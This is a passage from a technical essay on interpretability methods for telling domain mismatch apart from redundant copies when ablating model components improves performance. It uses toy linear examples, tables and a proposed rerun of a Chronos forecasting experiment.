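The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. In a linear model scored by squared error, it equals

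2*w*₁*w*₂ E[*x*₁*x*₂],

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the components' outputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ their weights, and E the average over the test data. For two copies this gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08. For two uncorrelated features that serve other domains it gives zero, so their effects simply add up. The formula also reveals a weakness of the test. Any two features with correlated outputs interact, even if neither could replace the other.

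Gong and colleagues found that attention heads in GPT-2 small interact strongly. Removing the three main heads for completing the sentence about Mary and John reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the same pattern for a larger group of heads involved in copying repeated text.

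Some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) is about a network trained on gene activity in cells. In a companion study, removing two features from the same biological pathway typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. The ratio would be above 1 for copies that can replace one another, and below 1 for features that work like links in a chain, because removing one link already breaks the chain.

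If inserting an autoencoder worsens performance by a fixed amount, that also pushes the ratio below 1, because the joint removal includes that amount only once. This probably happened in the larger Chronos run. The test should therefore measure every effect from the same baseline, with the autoencoder's error added back.

The effects of removing pairs are enough to predict the effect of removing any larger group in the linear model, but not in a transformer. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) trained a method for choosing attention heads on the effects of removing pairs, then added data on removing larger groups. The added data reduced the method's error by 2% to 20%, depending on the number of heads. Experiments should also vary the order of removal, since three heads in GPT-Neo went from harmful to useful after a fourth was removed.

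### Refitting the readout

Another test is to retrain only the readout on target data and then repeat the ablation. In the copies example, the retrained readout gives each copy a weight of 1/8 instead of 0.2. In the domain example, it gives the feature a weight of zero. The table shows the error on the target data for the copies example and the excess error on the target data for the domain example.

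| | Domain example | Copies example |
|---|---|---|
| Original readout, nothing removed | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Original readout, one component removed | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Refitted readout, nothing removed | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Refitted readout, one component removed | 0.00 | 0.57 |

The last row assumes that the readout is refitted after the removal. Without refitting, the error with three copies is 0.58. Either way, removing a copy now increases the error, because the copy contains useful information and the readout no longer overweights it. Removing the feature from another domain makes no difference, because the readout already gives it no weight.

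The contrast is less sharp if the feature has some value on the target. Suppose its best weight there is 0.3. That is less than half of 0.8, so removal before refitting still helps, lowering the excess error from 0.25 to 0.09. After refitting, removal raises the error from 0 to 0.09, so it is harmful here too. Harm from removal after refitting therefore suggests copies only if removing pairs and groups also points to copies.

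A gain that survives refitting would be a clearer result. Neither toy model can produce one with a linear readout and plenty of target data, so the cause would have to be in the measurement or in layers before the readout that process the removed component's output.

Limited data can also produce such a gain. Fitting one unnecessary weight to *n* examples adds roughly *σ*²/*n* to the error on new data, where *σ*² is the variance the model cannot explain. With 64 unnecessary weights and 640 examples, the error rises by about a tenth of *σ*². Removing the features would then help by reducing overfitting. A readout that has not finished training can also produce a misleading gain, as happened when researchers deleted layers from image classifiers.

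Dokme and Vishwanath's results show why refitting the classifier matters. They kept its weights fixed, and accuracy did not fall steadily as they removed more features. It was 10.9% without the top ten features but 16.1% without the top 100. They saw a similar recovery with another autoencoder and suggest that, in that case, features with positive and negative weights had balanced each other. Refitting would show whether the remaining features lacked the information or the classifier was using them badly.

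### Fine-tuning first

Fine-tuning extends the same idea to the whole network. Both explanations predict that the gain from removal will disappear once the network fits the target, so researchers cannot tell them apart by testing only the fully tuned network. But the explanations differ in how they predict the gain will disappear, which researchers can check by repeating the ablation at several points during fine-tuning.

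In the domain example, fine-tuning moves the weight *w* from 0.8 to 0, and the gain from removal is *w*². This gain is still 0.16 halfway through and reaches zero only at the end. In the copies example, fine-tuning moves each weight from 0.2 to 0.125, and removing one copy changes the error by *w*(2 − 11*w*). Removal stops helping once *w* falls to about 0.18, a quarter of the way through, and does harm after that. Removing a feature whose best weight on the target is small and positive would also go from helping to hurting, though later than removing a copy would if that best weight is small enough.

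A gain that shrinks but persists is hard to interpret. Deleting layers from fine-tuned language models still raised accuracy in all six reported cases, but the fine-tuning may have been incomplete.

Fine-tuning can also change how sensitive a network is to ablation in general. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the most active 1% of neurons did less harm in medically fine-tuned models than in the models they started from. A smaller gain after fine-tuning might therefore only mean that every ablation has a smaller effect. Removing random components before and after fine-tuning would test this.

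### Rescaling instead of removing

A researcher can also try multiplying a component's output by different factors, from 0 to perhaps slightly above 1. In the domain example, the best factor is 0. In the copies example, multiplying the output of all four copies by 0.625 works best and lowers the error from 0.68 to 0.50, while removing one copy lowers it only to 0.64. If weakening a group works much better than removing any one of its members, the network was probably relying too heavily on that group.

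Rescaling other parts of the network helps to detect changes in confidence and length. To test for a change in confidence, the researcher divides the logits of the intact and ablated networks by separate constants, each chosen to minimise log loss on other target data. If the ablated network then loses its advantage, removing the component had mainly corrected the network's confidence.

To test whether the gain comes from a change in the residual stream's length, the researcher removes the component but keeps every normalisation factor at its value from the intact run. If the gain disappears, it came from rescaling the rest of the stream. Gong and colleagues used a similar control when searching for backup heads. Fixing the normalisation made the backups easier to identify, so rescaling did not produce the result.

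The choice of scale matters too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, mean and resample ablation each leave a different amount of the original signal, and that the amount varies with the input. They measure it by comparing two statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron's value is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, then on their scale from 1 (intact) to −1 (reversed), replacing *a* with *v* leaves a signal of strength

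*λ* = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′).

Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 for both removes the information. Zero ablation sets it to 0 instead, which gives *λ* = −2 for the true statement, reversing and doubling the signal, and *λ* = 2 for the false one, doubling the signal. On a test with mostly false statements, zero ablation could therefore raise accuracy by strengthening a useful signal rather than removing it.

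### Training on one domain or several

The test that takes the most compute is to train new networks that differ only in their training data. If removing a component helps because the training domains conflict, it should help in a network trained on several domains and tested on one of them, but not in a network trained on that domain alone.

Redundancy also predicts no gain in the network trained on the target alone, because its readout suits the target's noise. The researcher can therefore test that network on the same kind of data with more noise. The copies example predicts a gain there, even though the network was trained on no other domain. However, noisier data can also lower the best weight of a feature that exists only once, so the researcher should also remove pairs and groups in this network.

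Yoo and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict between domains depends on the network. They trained classifiers on cars alone, on cars plus 40 other vehicle classes, and on cars plus 1,000 varied classes, and then tested them on new car classes. The table shows Recall@1 in percent.

| | Cars | Cars and vehicles | Cars and 1,000 varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random starting weights | 27.0 | 44.9 | 31.6 |
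| ResNet-50, random starting weights | 21.0 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 89.5 | 89.1 | 76.0 |

The pretrained network lost more than 13 points with the varied classes, which is consistent with a conflict, but the larger untrained network lost none. The training sets also differed in size, so these networks were not properly matched. Yoo and colleagues did not remove components, so it is unknown whether ablation could have recovered the lost points.

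A comparison between a network trained on mixed domains and one trained only on the target domain can match the total number of examples or the number from the target domain, but not both, because the mixed network also trains on examples from other domains. Researchers would need to run both versions, each with several random starting points, to avoid mistaking a difference in training for a conflict between domains.

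### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Features that serve other domains | Surplus copies | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate on every domain | Harm in the domains the features serve | Similar harm in all equally noisy domains | Differences in noise between domains |
| Compare with random removal | Only the chosen features help | Any copy in the group helps | Poor matching; a change in the preferred answer |
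| Remove pairs and groups | Effects add up if the features are uncorrelated | Each further removal costs more | Correlated features; the cost of inserting an autoencoder |
| Refit the readout | Removal makes no difference, or does harm if the feature has some value | Removal does harm | Too little data or training |
| Fine-tune first | The gain fades gradually | The gain soon turns into harm | A general change in sensitivity to ablation |
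| Rescale | Each feature has its own best strength, which may be zero | Weakening the whole group works better than removing one copy | Changes in confidence or length |
| Train on one domain or several | A gain only after mixed training | A gain on noisier data even after training on one domain | Unequal amounts of data |

### When both causes are present

A network can also contain several copies of a feature that serves other domains. Suppose four components each carry a copy of the feature from the domain example, with a weight of 0.2 each, so the total weight is still 0.8. The table shows the excess error as the copies are removed.

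| Copies removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains 1 and 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Domain 3 (target) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Removing a component helps in domain 3 because the feature is useless there. The improvement is gradual because each component holds only a quarter of the total weight. The tests would support both explanations, because removal does harm in domains 1 and 2, removing any copy has the same effect, and each further removal does 0.08 more harm than the last. After refitting on domain 3, removing a copy makes no difference.

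Progressive ablation would then reduce error smoothly, much as Mishra reported for the last encoder layer of Chronos. The two explanations for that decline can therefore both be true, because one concerns whether the information suits the target and the other concerns how many components carry it.

### Rerunning the Chronos experiment

A new experiment should first test whether removing features improves the model at all. On the same ETT windows, it should score the unpatched model, the model with the complete reconstruction inserted, and the model with 64 features removed, both with and without the reconstruction error added back. If the model with features removed and the error added back does not beat the unpatched model, the other tests are unnecessary. Mishra's published figures make this the most likely outcome.

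The first comparison can avoid sampling noise because Chronos assigns a probability to every bin. A researcher can give the model the true values up to each step and calculate the exact log loss of the next value. Full 64-step forecasts still require sample paths, but their scores would be much more reliable with 100 paths instead of four, a CRPS estimate that excludes self-pairs, and windows that do not overlap.

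If the gain is real, the next step is to repeat the ablation on all 28 training datasets, preferably on stretches that Chronos did not see in training. If domain adaptation explains the gain, the ablation should do harm mainly on the 19 datasets that do not concern energy, because they probably resemble ETT least. Differences in noise alone can produce a similar pattern, so the researcher should also measure the noise in each dataset, for instance by how well the best available model forecasts it.

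The experiment should then compare the same features with 99 random sets of 64, matched for how often the features are active and for the length of the vector removed. If the chosen set outperforms all 99, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%. The ranking by vector length can stay the same, but any new ranking that uses forecast errors needs separate windows for choosing and testing the features.

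To look for copies, the researcher can remove each of the 2,016 pairs of the 64 features in turn and measure the interaction. Features with strong positive interactions form candidate groups, and the researcher can then remove each group as a whole. Random pairs with equally correlated activity would serve as a control.

The natural weights to refit are the cross-attention weights through which the decoder receives the last encoder layer's output. The researcher can train these on the earlier part of each ETT series, keep the rest of Chronos fixed, and ablate the features on the later part. If ablation still helps after refitting, that would not rule out both explanations as firmly as in the toy models, because cross-attention is not a linear readout. Further checks would be to fine-tune the whole network and ablate the features at several checkpoints, to weaken the 64 features by varying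 amounts, and to correct the confidence of the intact and ablated models separately.

Training matched networks only makes sense at a smaller scale. One small version of Chronos could train on all the datasets and another on the energy datasets alone, with ETT held out from both. The original also trained on blends of series from different datasets, but neither small version should. If removal helps only in the network trained on all the datasets and does harm mainly outside energy, domain adaptation is the better explanation. If removal also helps in the energy network, and the harm rises with each copy removed, redundancy is part of the explanation.
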